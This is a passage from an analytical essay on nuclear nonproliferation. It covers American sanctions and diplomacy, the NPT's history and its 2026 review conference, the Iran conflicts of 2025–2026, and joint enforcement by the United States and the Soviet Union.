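France has offered to replace part of the American umbrella. President Emmanuel Macron outlined a possible European deterrent built around French forces in a speech on March 2, 2026, which Tabatabai and Drennan (2026) analyse in *The Europeanization of Deterrence*. His policy of "forward deterrence" includes the first increase in French warheads since 1992 and joint exercises with allies. CNBC reported that nine countries, including Germany and Greece, had joined. If Germany stays without a bomb because France protects it, its restraint would still depend on a protector,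 and would be little evidence of what Germany would do without one. The French arsenal is much smaller than the American one, and France has fewer troops to station abroad as proof that it would fight.

No ally has announced a decision to build nuclear weapons. The Japanese and South Korean governments continue to say they do not seek them, according to the Congressional Research Service. To build them, Germany would have to overcome treaty commitments and political, economic and technical obstacles.

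The mechanism predicts the rise in talk and hedging. The evidence for Lanoszka's emphasis on troops is more mixed, since the Polish prime minister's remark and much of the European debate came before the withdrawals of May 2026. Harsh words and the threat to Greenland seem to have done damage before many soldiers left. It is harder to interpret the fact that no ally has decided to build a bomb. This could mean that allies have their own reasons for restraint, but most American troops are still in place, the nuclear promise formally stands, and two years is a short time for such a decision. West Germany took fifteen years after Adenauer's promise to sign the treaty.

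Allies also have to consider how Washington would react. An analyst named Lee told SpaceWar that South Korea could not in practice go nuclear without at least tacit American approval. CSIS's *Friendly Proliferation*, a study of the American debate, finds that most experts still oppose allies getting the bomb but that a growing minority is curious about the idea. If that minority set American policy and South Korea still did not build a bomb, its restraint would be much stronger evidence of free cooperation than anything it did in the 1970s.

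## American sanctions, diplomacy and force against the spread of nuclear weapons

The pressure on West Germany, South Korea and Taiwan was part of a wider American effort. Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that the United States has gone to extraordinary lengths since the start of the nuclear age to slow, halt and reverse the spread of the bomb. He treats treaties, alliances, sanctions and preventive attacks as linked tools for this purpose. Washington used them on friends and enemies alike. It wanted to protect itself from nuclear attack and to stay free to intervene abroad, which even a small foreign nuclear arsenal might deter it from doing.

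Gavin argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons was a central aim of American strategy in its own right, and that neither containing the Soviet Union nor pursuing an open world economy can explain what the United States did. The American treatment of West Germany fits his view, because a government that cared only about containment might have welcomed a better-armed ally on the front line.

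The effort was less steady than this suggests. Eisenhower was willing to let selected allies have the bomb. Nixon seemed ambivalent about proliferation only five years after China's first test had alarmed Washington, as the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann points out in Saunders, Coe and colleagues' *Roundtable XI-9* (2019), a set of reviews of Nicholas Miller's book *Stopping the Bomb*. Fuhrmann suspects that individual presidents' beliefs mattered. If so, other governments had some reason to wait and see whether an American threat was serious.

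### Why successful threats are hard to see

Miller, who reviewed Gerzhoy's work on West Germany, dates the firmer American policy to two nuclear tests. China's test in 1964 convinced officials that one new nuclear state could lead others to build weapons too. India's test in 1974 revived that fear and showed that exports for peaceful purposes could help a country build a bomb. In the second half of the 1970s Congress passed laws that committed the United States to punish states that took certain steps towards nuclear weapons. This made the threat more credible to foreign governments, because punishment no longer depended only on who was president.

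In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), Miller argues that the threat of sanctions worked mainly by deterring governments from starting nuclear programmes. Leaders consider the likely punishment beforehand, and those who depend on American trade, aid or protection decide against a programme because they have much to lose. Their countries never appear on any list of sanctioned states. This creates a strong selection effect, because the governments that go ahead either depend little on the United States or want the bomb badly enough to accept the punishment, and sanctions usually fail against them.

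The visible record of sanctions could be misleading. Suppose twenty governments would like a bomb. Fifteen of them depend heavily on the United States and drop the idea as soon as Congress threatens sanctions. The other five go ahead, Washington sanctions them, and one stops. In the record, sanctions appear to have worked in one case out of five, although American policy stopped sixteen of the twenty governments. But the record would look the same if the fifteen had never wanted a bomb, in which case American policy would have stopped only one.

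Miller therefore needed evidence with which to distinguish deterred governments from uninterested ones. He used a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of nonproliferation sanctions imposed by the United States, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. In the book he judges a state's dependence on the United States by trade, economic and military aid, and the presence of American troops. If the threat of sanctions kept states from starting programmes, dependence should have discouraged them more after the threat became credible than before.

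The results fit Miller's argument. States that depended on the United States were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place, and Saunders and colleagues report a similar pattern whether or not Miller's models account for NPT membership. Once a programme was running, sanctions succeeded in only three of 22 cases. The failures include South Africa from 1975 to 1982, Pakistan in 1977 and 1978, and North Korea since 2002. Miller concluded in his 2014 dissertation, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that the deterrent effect largely explains the decline in the number of states seeking the bomb.

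Sanctions can still stop a running programme if the government misjudged the risk when it started. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before Congress had made the threat credible, so they did not expect such a severe response. A government may also expect sanctions only from the United States and then face them from many countries at once. Fuhrmann uses this to explain why Iraq backed down and why Iran did so for a time.

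Other changes in the mid-1970s, besides the American laws, weaken the inference. The main exporters of nuclear technology formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricted what a would-be nuclear state could buy, and more countries joined the NPT. Fuhrmann worries that Miller's comparison of the years before and after 1976 may credit sanctions with some of the treaty's effect. Comparing dependent states with independent ones helps, because a general loss of interest in the bomb should appear in both groups. But the comparison does not fully solve the problem if dependent states also relied more on American reactors and fuel, since tighter export rules would then have affected them more.

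Dependence also combines American leverage with American protection, which can itself reduce a country's interest in the bomb. Miller says that dependent states are probably more sensitive to norms that the United States promotes. His comparison of the periods before and after 1976 reduces this problem, since many of these countries already had American protection before then. But few states started weapons programmes after 1976, so his result depends heavily on a small number of cases.

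Andrew Coe, another reviewer, doubts Miller's claim that rewards work less well than sanctions. Both make stopping a weapons program more attractive relative to continuing it, so they should work under similar conditions. Coe thinks rewards failed with France and Pakistan because both countries expected to receive them whatever they did. He also says Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which had its own reasons to oppose the spread of the bomb.

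Fuhrmann reads the book as implying that far more than nine states would have nuclear weapons today without American policy. The statistics are stronger evidence that American policy kept the number down than that it made so large a difference. The most direct evidence would be records of governments that discussed building a bomb, considered American sanctions and chose not to start, but governments tend to leave few records of decisions to do nothing.

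### How Washington recruited members for the treaty

Sanctions were only one of the methods the United States used. In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that states joined the NPT and the agreements around it because of American effort. *Beyond Nonproliferation Hegemony* (Shaw 2022) describes the four tools in her account. Low-cost diplomacy consists of routine messages from embassies and at the United Nations. High-cost diplomacy uses up a leader's time and political credit, such as when the president makes a direct request. Positive inducements include help with civilian nuclear energy. Coercion includes threats to withhold other assistance.

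The right tool depends on a state's embeddedness, Gibbons's term for how closely it is attached to the American-led order, which she classes as high, moderate, weak or antagonistic. Miller summarises Gibbons's expectations in Craig, Amadae and colleagues' *Roundtable Review 15-35* (2024), a discussion of her book. Highly embedded states share many of Washington's interests and values, so they join nonproliferation agreements fairly quickly after modest diplomatic effort. States with weaker ties need rewards or personal appeals. Antagonistic states face coercion, which often fails.

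Japan had close ties to the United States, relied on its nuclear umbrella and was developing a very large civilian nuclear industry. It signed the NPT in 1970 but did not ratify it until 1976, which seems slow for a state that should have needed little persuading. Gibbons's own evidence includes hints from the United States and Canada that Japan's supplies of nuclear technology would be at risk if it did not ratify.

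Indonesia and Egypt were leading members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of states that stayed outside the two Cold War blocs. Indonesia ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1979, and American pressure was a key part of its decision. Egypt signed in 1968 and ratified in 1981. Its willingness to follow Washington varied widely with regional security and domestic politics. The United States later asked both countries to adopt the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access to information and sites. Indonesia adopted it, as did Japan, but Egypt still refuses.

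Cuba is the most surprising case. In 1967, five years after the Cuban missile crisis, the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko said that Cuba's participation in the nonproliferation rules did "not relate to the Soviet Union". Cuba stayed out of the NPT for decades. In 2002, while Washington was preparing to invade Iraq, John Bolton, a senior State Department official, claimed without proof that Cuba had a biological weapons programme. Cuba joined the NPT that year, apparently because it feared an attack. Gibbons notes that a security-based theory would predict the opposite, since a frightened state should want a stronger deterrent.

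These cases are better evidence that Washington recruited treaty members than that it prevented them from building bombs. Cuba's accession did not remove a bomb programme, and a government may sign a treaty because it has no plans that the treaty would prevent. Shaw thinks Gibbons should have distinguished more clearly between the decision to join and the decision to build. Membership still brings inspections and makes a later weapons programme easier to identify as a violation.

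### The permanent extension in 1995

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a fixed period. Washington wanted it to become permanent. Many non-nuclear states were reluctant to give up a recurring chance to bargain, because the nuclear powers had made little progress towards disarmament, which the treaty obliged them to negotiate.

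The American negotiator Thomas Graham travelled from capital to capital before the conference to secure commitments. Ambassadors to the United Nations usually had wide discretion over their votes, and he wanted their governments to bind them in advance. Indonesia called for the United States to accept the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, a ban on all nuclear explosions that was still being negotiated. Gibbons argues that Washington persuaded South Africa not to support this demand, and so divided the Non-Aligned states that might have resisted together.

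The conference extended the treaty indefinitely in May 1995, without a vote. Gibbons concludes that the non-nuclear states received no legally binding commitments in return. The United States later signed the test ban but has never ratified it. Egypt wanted action on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, but the extension did not meet its demands. This outcome is hard to explain as a fair exchange, so Gibbons gives great weight to American persuasion, rewards and threats.

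But other states also wanted the treaty to be permanent. Canada introduced the resolution to extend it, and more than a hundred states co-sponsored the resolution. Michal Onderco, who has written a book on the conference, argues in the Craig and colleagues roundtable that the United States would have struggled to win over many countries without the European Union. Some supporters may have been sincere, because a permanent rule suits states that will forgo nuclear weapons only if others do. American pressure probably did more to produce an uncontested result than to create support for the treaty itself.

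### How much of this was coercion?

Gibbons presents coercion as rare, but Miller sees a good deal of it in Gibbons's evidence. Japan had to consider its nuclear supplies, and American officials threatened Egypt and South Africa. A personal appeal from the president may contain no threat, but the leader who receives it will probably wonder how a refusal would affect relations. If such implicit threats count as coercion, it was common even towards friendly states. Counting them strengthens the argument that restraint depended on American enforcement, but it also makes Gibbons's four tools harder to tell apart.

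Miller also questions her claim that the regime weakens when Washington neglects it. Nixon and Reagan did pursue laxer policies in some cases, but that alone does not show that other states became less willing to join the regime or obey its rules. Miller suggests checking whether signatures and ratifications slowed under Nixon and picked up again under Ford and Carter. Without such a test, the argument is close to circular, because it treats lax American policy as evidence that the regime weakened.

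Onderco objects that Gibbons relies mainly on American archives and often lacks the perspective of the countries under pressure. Documents written in Washington tend to emphasize Washington's role. He points to European money and diplomacy, including pressure on the former Soviet republics to give up the nuclear weapons on their territory. Gibbons replies that the regime needs a hegemon, but not necessarily the United States. Campbell Craig, who introduced the roundtable, argues that if power is spreading among several states, no other hegemon may be available, and Gibbons's argument then awkwardly becomes a case for preserving American dominance.

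Tom Sauer doubts that the regime succeeded, since the number of nuclear-armed states has risen from five to nine since it began. Gibbons answers that many people in the 1960s expected far more nuclear-armed states, and that the regime dissuaded some of the likely candidates. Craig agrees with Sauer that a failed prediction proves little, because the forecasters may have been wrong, but still guesses that more states would have the bomb without the regime. His guess is reasonable, because American pressure stopped South Korea and Taiwan while they were pursuing the bomb.

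Sauer and Miller find Gibbons's treatment of disarmament puzzling because she shows that American progress on disarmament had little influence on earlier decisions to join, yet recommends more of it to sustain future support. She replies that the old methods worked while American power was unrivalled, and that complaints of hypocrisy will do more damage if that power declines. Her position is consistent, but the cases in her book come from the period when Washington could safely ignore those complaints.

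S. M. Amadae accepts that the United States led the nonproliferation effort, but asks whom it served. Kindleberger's hegemon bears the burden of providing a benefit that everyone shares. In Amadae's reading, by contrast, Washington limited the forces of possible opponents while keeping a nuclear strategy that includes the option of striking first, and it offered no promise of protection to many of the states it pressured. She compares this with China's practice of linking nonproliferation to nuclear-free zones. Gibbons replies that the regime is compatible with many nuclear strategies, and that supporters of more defensive ones often favour it too. Amadae also objects that Gibbons never shows that the regime's benefits outweighed its burdens, which were very heavy where the United States turned from diplomacy to force.

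### Where pressure failed or Washington looked away

Pakistan depended on American aid, so it should have been easier to stop than most countries seeking nuclear weapons. Washington cut that aid in 1979 over Pakistan's enrichment work. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, the United States needed Pakistan to help arm the Afghan resistance, and nonproliferation became a lower priority, according to Fuhrmann. Reagan resumed aid on a large scale, which showed Pakistan that it could receive American money and still build the bomb.

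From 1985 Congress required the president to certify each year, as a condition of aid, that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1990, although American intelligence had followed the programme closely for years. When Bush stopped certifying, aid ended again, but by then the Soviet army had left Afghanistan and Pakistan was close to finishing its work. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. The United States had leverage over Pakistan but chose to use it for something other than stopping the programme.

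The United States treated Israel more gently still. In 1969 Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding. As historians reconstruct it, Israel would not test or announce a weapon, and the United States would stop pressing it to join the NPT. In the Saunders and colleagues roundtable, the historian Jayita Sarkar asks why tests by China and India caused such fear in Washington when British, French and Israeli weapons did not, and raises the possibility of a divide between rich and poor countries. Gavin's phrase "friend and foe alike" describes the general policy better than it describes these exceptions.

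North Korea, by contrast, depended very little on the United States. It joined the NPT in 1985 but secretly worked on plutonium. In 1994 it agreed to freeze that work in exchange for fuel oil and two civilian reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused it of running a second secret programme, this one to enrich uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. More American sanctions could do little damage because North Korea hardly traded with the United States and China kept its economy running. Military action risked heavy shelling of Seoul, which lies within artillery range of the border.

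Miller's theory accounts for this failure, since a state outside the American sphere has little to lose. American threats worked best on governments already friendly to Washington and worst in the most dangerous cases, where governments regarded the United States as their main enemy.

### Iraq, Libya and the price of force

After a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991, international inspectors found a large secret bomb programme and dismantled it. United Nations sanctions stayed in place. In March 2003 the United States and Britain invaded, saying that Saddam Hussein still had forbidden weapons and programmes. American investigators later concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991, so sanctions and inspections had already secured the nuclear restraint that the invaders said they were fighting for.

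In the roundtable by Craig and colleagues, Amadae cites the political scientist John Mueller's estimate that the Iraq war killed hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and thousands of Americans and cost billions of dollars. Not all of this can be attributed to nonproliferation. Craig thinks hawks in Washington and London wanted the war anyway, and that the nonproliferation regime let them wage it in the name of an international good. This only partly defends the regime, because a rule that a powerful state can use as a pretext is itself harmful.

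Sanctions can also kill. Amadae repeats a claim linking the sanctions on Iraq to the deaths of half a million children, but the figure rests on surveys from the 1990s that later household surveys contradicted and that demographers now regard as unreliable. The sanctions did impoverish ordinary Iraqis. Mueller also blames Western sanctions for famine conditions in North Korea, but the loss of Soviet support, floods and the government's own food policies were major causes.

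The selection effect makes it hard to weigh these harms against the benefits. Nobody has a good estimate of how many deaths the prevented bombs would have caused, so there is no basis for assuming that the hidden benefits offset the known harms. Threats alone seem to have worked on states that depended on the United States, which left hostile and isolated states as the main targets of long sanctions and war. The people harmed were therefore mostly in countries where American leverage was weakest.

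In December 2003, nine months after the invasion of Iraq, Muammar Gaddafi agreed to give up Libya's nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. This at first seemed to be a success for the threat of force. Fear may have contributed, but secret talks had begun before the invasion, and Gaddafi badly wanted relief from sanctions. American aircraft removed the most sensitive nuclear equipment in early 2004, and the United States restored normal relations over the next few years.

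After an uprising began against Gaddafi in 2011, the United States and its allies bombed his forces under a United Nations mandate to protect civilians. Rebels killed him that October. North Korean officials said publicly that Libya's disarmament had been a trap. Libya had been far from a working bomb in 2003, so it is uncertain whether keeping the programme would have saved him. But his death made it harder for other governments to believe that they would be safe if they complied. American coercion had depended on that belief, as it had in West Germany.

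### Iran after two wars

Iran had its own reason to doubt American promises. In 2015 it agreed with six major powers to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent, a level suited to power stations. President Trump withdrew from the agreement in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran, which denies seeking a bomb, then enriched well beyond them. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at 60 percent, close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By a common measure, that is enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

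Israel, joined by the United States, bombed Iran for twelve days that month. Iranian officials counted more than a thousand dead. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged all of Iran's enrichment plants except one at Isfahan. Iran declared that plant in 2025, but it has never been inspected, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks whether states use nuclear material peacefully, has had no access to the bombed facilities since.

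A second and much larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli strikes. The first strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, according to Asharq Al-Awsat (2026). Hürriyet Daily News reports new attacks on nuclear facilities, although Reuters reports that the June 2025 campaign did the main damage to the enrichment plants. The fighting led to a ceasefire in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. Under the draft memorandum, Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium, and the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026).

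The memorandum soon broke down in a dispute over the Strait of Hormuz. Because the strait had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, the economic cost of the war has spread far beyond the countries fighting it. In early December 2026, The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) described an American naval blockade of Iranian ports, repeated reports of ships striking mines, and American escorts for tankers. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to mediate, but on 1 December, according to the Greek site Newsit (2026), Trump said he was no longer seeking any kind of deal with Iran.

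Inspectors do not fully know what remains of the programme. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in October that there was no indication that Iran had tried to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities. That is some evidence that force set the programme back. But his inspectors cannot account for the 440 kilograms, and in September they visited only the Bushehr power station. In its report of 13 November the agency said it could not confirm that all of Iran's declared nuclear material had remained in peaceful use.

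Diplomatic pressure has not restored inspectors' access. In September the agency's board referred Iran to the UN Security Council for "non-compliance", the first such referral in twenty years. At the November board meeting, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's deputy foreign minister, said inspectors could return to the damaged sites only after the war had permanently ended and Iran's conditions had been met, Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

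Force thus delayed Iran's program but reduced what outsiders can verify. Before June 2025, inspectors could measure Iran's uranium stockpile, though they disliked its size. The plants are now in ruins, but the material that would matter most in a secret effort may be intact. Enriching uranium from 60 percent to bomb grade takes far fewer centrifuges than reaching 60 percent, so a small hidden plant might be enough. What the strikes achieved depends heavily on whether the uranium is buried under rubble or in a place that only Iran knows.

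### The NPT in 2026

The dispute also dominated the NPT Review Conference, where the treaty's 191 members assess how it is working roughly every five years. The four-week conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed document. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put his final draft forward for adoption. The conferences of 2015 and 2022 had also failed to agree on a document, and Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026) dates the last agreed one to 2010.

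Negotiators had cut much of the text's substance to try to reach agreement. According to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026), an early draft mentioned Iran's "non-compliance", but the last version stated only that Iran must "never" develop nuclear weapons, and even this was in brackets because members still disagreed. Negotiators also dropped expressions of concern about North Korea and a direct call on Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, the treaty limiting their arsenals that expired in February 2026.

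The United States accused Iran of violating the treaty and refusing inspections. Iran accused the United States and its allies of blocking consensus (Outlook India, *UN Nuclear Treaty Conference Ends Without Consensus Amid US-Iran Clash*). Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, attributes the deadlock to Iran and thinks such conferences should not focus on regional issues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds continuing divisions beyond Iran, over disarmament, nonproliferation and the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

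Different voting rules make it hard to tell, by comparing this failure with the American success of 1995, whether Washington has lost its ability to lead the regime. A majority could extend the treaty in 1995, so a few opponents could not have stopped it, whereas a review conference needs the agreement of everyone present. No state left the treaty after the failures of 2015 and 2022. Departures would be a better sign of decline than the lack of a final document, and North Korea is still the only state to have announced its withdrawal.

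Iran could become the second state to withdraw from the NPT. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reports that lawmakers submitted a withdrawal bill in September 2026. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that chooses the supreme leader, urged the government to revise its defence doctrine and consider leaving. The Romanian outlet Gândul's *Iranul ia în calcul dezvoltarea bombei atomice* reports that the Assembly called withdrawal a "necessity" for deterring attack. Ebrahim Azizi, who chairs parliament's national security committee, said on 23 November that parliament would pass a bill urgently once the leadership decided, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Iran ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal*.

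The leadership has not made that decision. The Russian newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda (2026) reported that Iran's foreign ministry confirmed the discussions but said the country remained a member and was meeting its obligations. The IAEA board's referral contradicts the claim about obligations. Leaving would require three months' notice and would give the United States and Israel a reason to attack again during that time. By staying, Iran keeps its membership as a bargaining chip and avoids offending Russia, which has said it does not want Iran to leave. Iran's continued membership is therefore weak evidence that it accepts the rule. Fear may explain that membership as much as it explained Cuba's decision to join in 2002.

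## Joint enforcement by the United States and the Soviet Union

The United States drafted most of the NPT with the Soviet Union, its main enemy, and both then pressed other states to join and comply. This was joint enforcement, in which two or more rival powers each press other states to follow the same rule. A state under pressure might not have noticed much difference between one enforcer and two, but neither superpower could force the other to take part.

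### Why both wanted fewer nuclear states

Moscow worried most about West Germany. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) draws on the historian Marc Trachtenberg to explain the Soviet threats against West Berlin in 1958 and 1961 as partly a warning that Moscow would not tolerate a West German bomb. Western governments understood the threats that way. Dean Rusk, Kennedy's secretary of state, thought the Soviets might treat a West German nuclear force as a reason for war.

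In August 1963 the two powers and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which allowed only underground nuclear tests. This made it harder for a state without the bomb to develop one. It also came with an unwritten understanding that West Germany would stay non-nuclear and the Soviet Union would leave West Berlin alone.

American officials worried about more than West Germany. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, estimated that as many as seven other countries could soon acquire nuclear weapons, including India, Japan, Sweden and Israel. In a regional nuclear crisis, intervening against a Soviet ally could start a war between the superpowers, while staying out would make American promises less credible everywhere. China's nuclear test in 1964 made these fears more urgent, because the CIA had considered the country close to bare subsistence.

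Moscow also stood to lose influence if more states acquired nuclear weapons, but it feared some new bombs more than others. A Soviet diplomat at the United Nations said that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension, but a West German one would raise the danger of a third world war. The historian Leopoldo Nuti cites the remark in Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), a set of reviews of research on proliferation.

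The main obstacle to a treaty was NATO's sharing of American nuclear weapons. In the second half of 1966, new evidence of Indian weapons work prompted both sides to compromise. Washington let the plan for a Multilateral Force lapse, and Moscow stopped demanding that Washington publicly disown it. Moscow also accepted West Germany's seat in the Nuclear Planning Group and stopped insisting on wording that would have banned NATO's practice of training allied crews to deliver American weapons in wartime.

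### What the treaty exchanged

Ireland had proposed a treaty at the United Nations in 1961, and a disarmament conference in Geneva discussed it. But Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, in *Durable institution under fire?*, find that the superpowers did most of the drafting in private and regularly rejected proposals from nonaligned states. A Brazilian diplomat who took part said that in his view "there were no negotiations" at the conference. The Americans and Soviets arrived with a joint text and their allies' votes.

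The NPT opened for signature in 1968. The five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 may keep their weapons, but promise not to transfer them to anyone or help other states make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear work. In exchange, they have a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and members able to help should share it. Every member also promises to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament.

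The promises to non-nuclear states were weak. Members could still trade civilian nuclear technology with non-members, and according to research Cameron cites, the United States was reluctant to give members extra help or to cut off important holdouts such as Brazil. The disarmament clause obliges members to pursue measures but sets no steps or dates.

Many states accepted these terms because they gained security from their neighbours' restraint. Sweden could have built a bomb fairly quickly. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden did not want one, but that its decision would depend on whether West Germany got one. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier 2008) uses Sweden as an example of a state that the treaty's own terms satisfied. The United States helped to meet Sweden's condition by pressing West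 Germany to forgo the bomb, so American enforcement there supported Sweden's seemingly free cooperation.

The NPT left enforcement to its members. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) notes that neither the treaty nor the IAEA has enforcement power. The IAEA's board can refer a violator to the UN Security Council, where both superpowers had a veto.

### Why coercion depended on consent

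Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), combine two older explanations of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty, as a grand bargain that most states accepted willingly and as a cartel through which strong states kept weak ones disarmed. In their game-theoretic model, restraint can spread widely only if the superpowers coerce some states, and the superpowers can sustain that coercion only if most other states comply willingly.

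As a hypothetical example, suppose that 30 states could build a bomb and the superpowers can coerce at most five. If the bargain satisfies 26 states, only four still want the bomb, and the superpowers can stop them all. If it satisfies only 15, the superpowers can stop five of the remaining 15, and the other ten will arm. Some of the satisfied states will then arm too, because they had agreed to hold back only if their neighbours did, and the rule will fail.

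When the rule holds in this example, the superpowers never threaten 26 of the 30 states. The restraint of those 26 may not all have been free cooperation, because many of them might have armed if the other four had.

The superpowers also needed assurances from each other. Coercing an ally can damage the alliance, so neither wanted to restrain its own clients while the other's clients armed. Coe and Vaynman call their cooperation "collusion" because the two powers agreed to it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of certain other states.

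To test their theory, Coe and Vaynman assembled a data set of superpower reactions to states that failed to join or comply with the NPT. They report that these reactions support the theory's predictions, and conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, contrary to earlier studies. Nuti, who doubts other parts of their argument, accepts that they offer abundant evidence of collusion. Both powers pressured reluctant states, responded to suspicious nuclear activity and withheld support from governments seeking the bomb. These reactions are good evidence that the superpowers worked towards the same end, but weaker evidence of how many bombs this prevented, which depends on what the other states would have done without the pressure.

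Coe and Vaynman also try to explain why the collusion began only in the 1960s. Until then, each superpower saw advantages in letting selected clients have the bomb. They argue that both powers learned from France's defiance within NATO and China's quarrel with Moscow how troublesome a nuclear-armed ally could be. Nuti gives more weight to Germany and to the Soviet Union's growing ability to strike America, which pushed both sides to stabilise Europe. If he is right, joint enforcement came partly from a wider settlement between the two powers, and a shared dislike of proliferation might not be enough to revive it.

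### Bribes and threats to client states

Verdier examines how the superpowers dealt with states that needed more than the treaty offered. In his model, each state has a local rival. A state gains z if only it has a bomb and loses z if only its rival has one. Building a bomb costs c. The superpowers can offer a reward, a, for joining the treaty and threaten a penalty, d, for staying out. The state joins if a + d is at least z − c, whether or not its rival arms.

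In an invented example that ignores penalties, z − c is 1 for the first state, 3 for the second and 8 for the third. If the superpowers offer every state the same reward, they must give 3 each to win over the first two, or 6 in all. If the treaty instead gives each member 1 and a private deal gives the second state 2 more, the total is only 4. Winning over the third state would take a reward of 8, so the superpowers will leave it out if its restraint is worth only 5 to them.

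Verdier sorts actual states in a similar way. Mexico, Peru and Senegal had little reason to want a bomb and ratified the treaty quickly. Most NATO and Warsaw Pact members needed protection in return for joining, while South Korea and Taiwan needed a mixture of promises and threats. India, Pakistan and Israel have never joined. Verdier expects the superpowers to punish such holdouts, although Israel largely escaped punishment.

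He finds that a state's decision to join the treaty is statistically related to its cost of compliance and to the rewards and threats it received. But joining is not the same as giving up a bomb. He also models the nuclear powers as a single player, and so assumes the cooperation between enemies that Coe and Vaynman try to explain.

Verdier links the decline of Soviet security guarantees in the late 1980s, and Russia's withdrawal of them in 1991, to faster nuclear work in North Korea, Iraq and Iran. North Korea fits this explanation best because it had lost a protector, whereas Iran had no alliance with the Soviet Union.

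### Closing the nuclear market

India's nuclear test of May 1974 used technology and material that the United States and Canada had supplied for civilian use. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, began organising the main nuclear exporters, and American officials consulted the Soviet Union that autumn. Relations between the superpowers had improved, and each had enough weapons to strike back after an attack, so the Soviet Union had little reason to obstruct this effort.

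The Nuclear Suppliers Group began in 1975 with seven members: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Japan and Canada. This brought in France, an important exporter that had not joined the NPT. The members agreed on guidelines for nuclear sales, and the group later grew to 48 countries.

Eliza Gheorghe's *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (2019) explains that competition among exporters is dangerous because each seller fears losing the sale, so a buyer can play them off against one another and demand better technology with fewer safeguards. A buyer that invites four suppliers to bid has 210 combinations to choose from if there are ten suppliers, but only one if there are four. The great powers try to limit what suppliers sell. Gheorghe expects them to do this best when one power dominates, less well when there are two, and worst when there are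 several. Intense rivalry between them also makes success less likely.

Gheorghe's historical count fits her theory. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974, two from 1975 to 1990, and one from 1991 to 2014. Another state gave them up in that last period. A new nuclear state appeared about every four years in the first period and every eight in the second. However, the first seven include the superpowers themselves. Without them, the early rate is one every six years, so the improvement after 1974 looks much smaller. Gheorghe also takes the desire for a bomb as given, so her count cannot separate the effect of a tighter market from a loss of interest.

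Tighter export rules made joining the NPT more attractive by making it harder for non-members to buy nuclear technology. In August 1978 B. J. Habibie, Indonesia's technology minister, urged parliament to ratify the treaty, arguing that this would lead to talks on foreign aid, especially nuclear cooperation. But many states complained that the suppliers were withholding peaceful technology that the treaty had promised them.

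Moscow helped to close the market but did not criticise India's test. Nuti explains that by then West Germany had signed the NPT, and that a nuclear-armed India might help to balance China. Washington made a similar exception for Pakistan after 1979.

### The South African test site of 1977

In the summer of 1977 a Soviet satellite found a suspected nuclear test site at Vastrap, in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. The site had two shafts about 750 feet deep, according to History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*. In early August the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to prevent a new nuclear state, as the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023) recounts. He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan.

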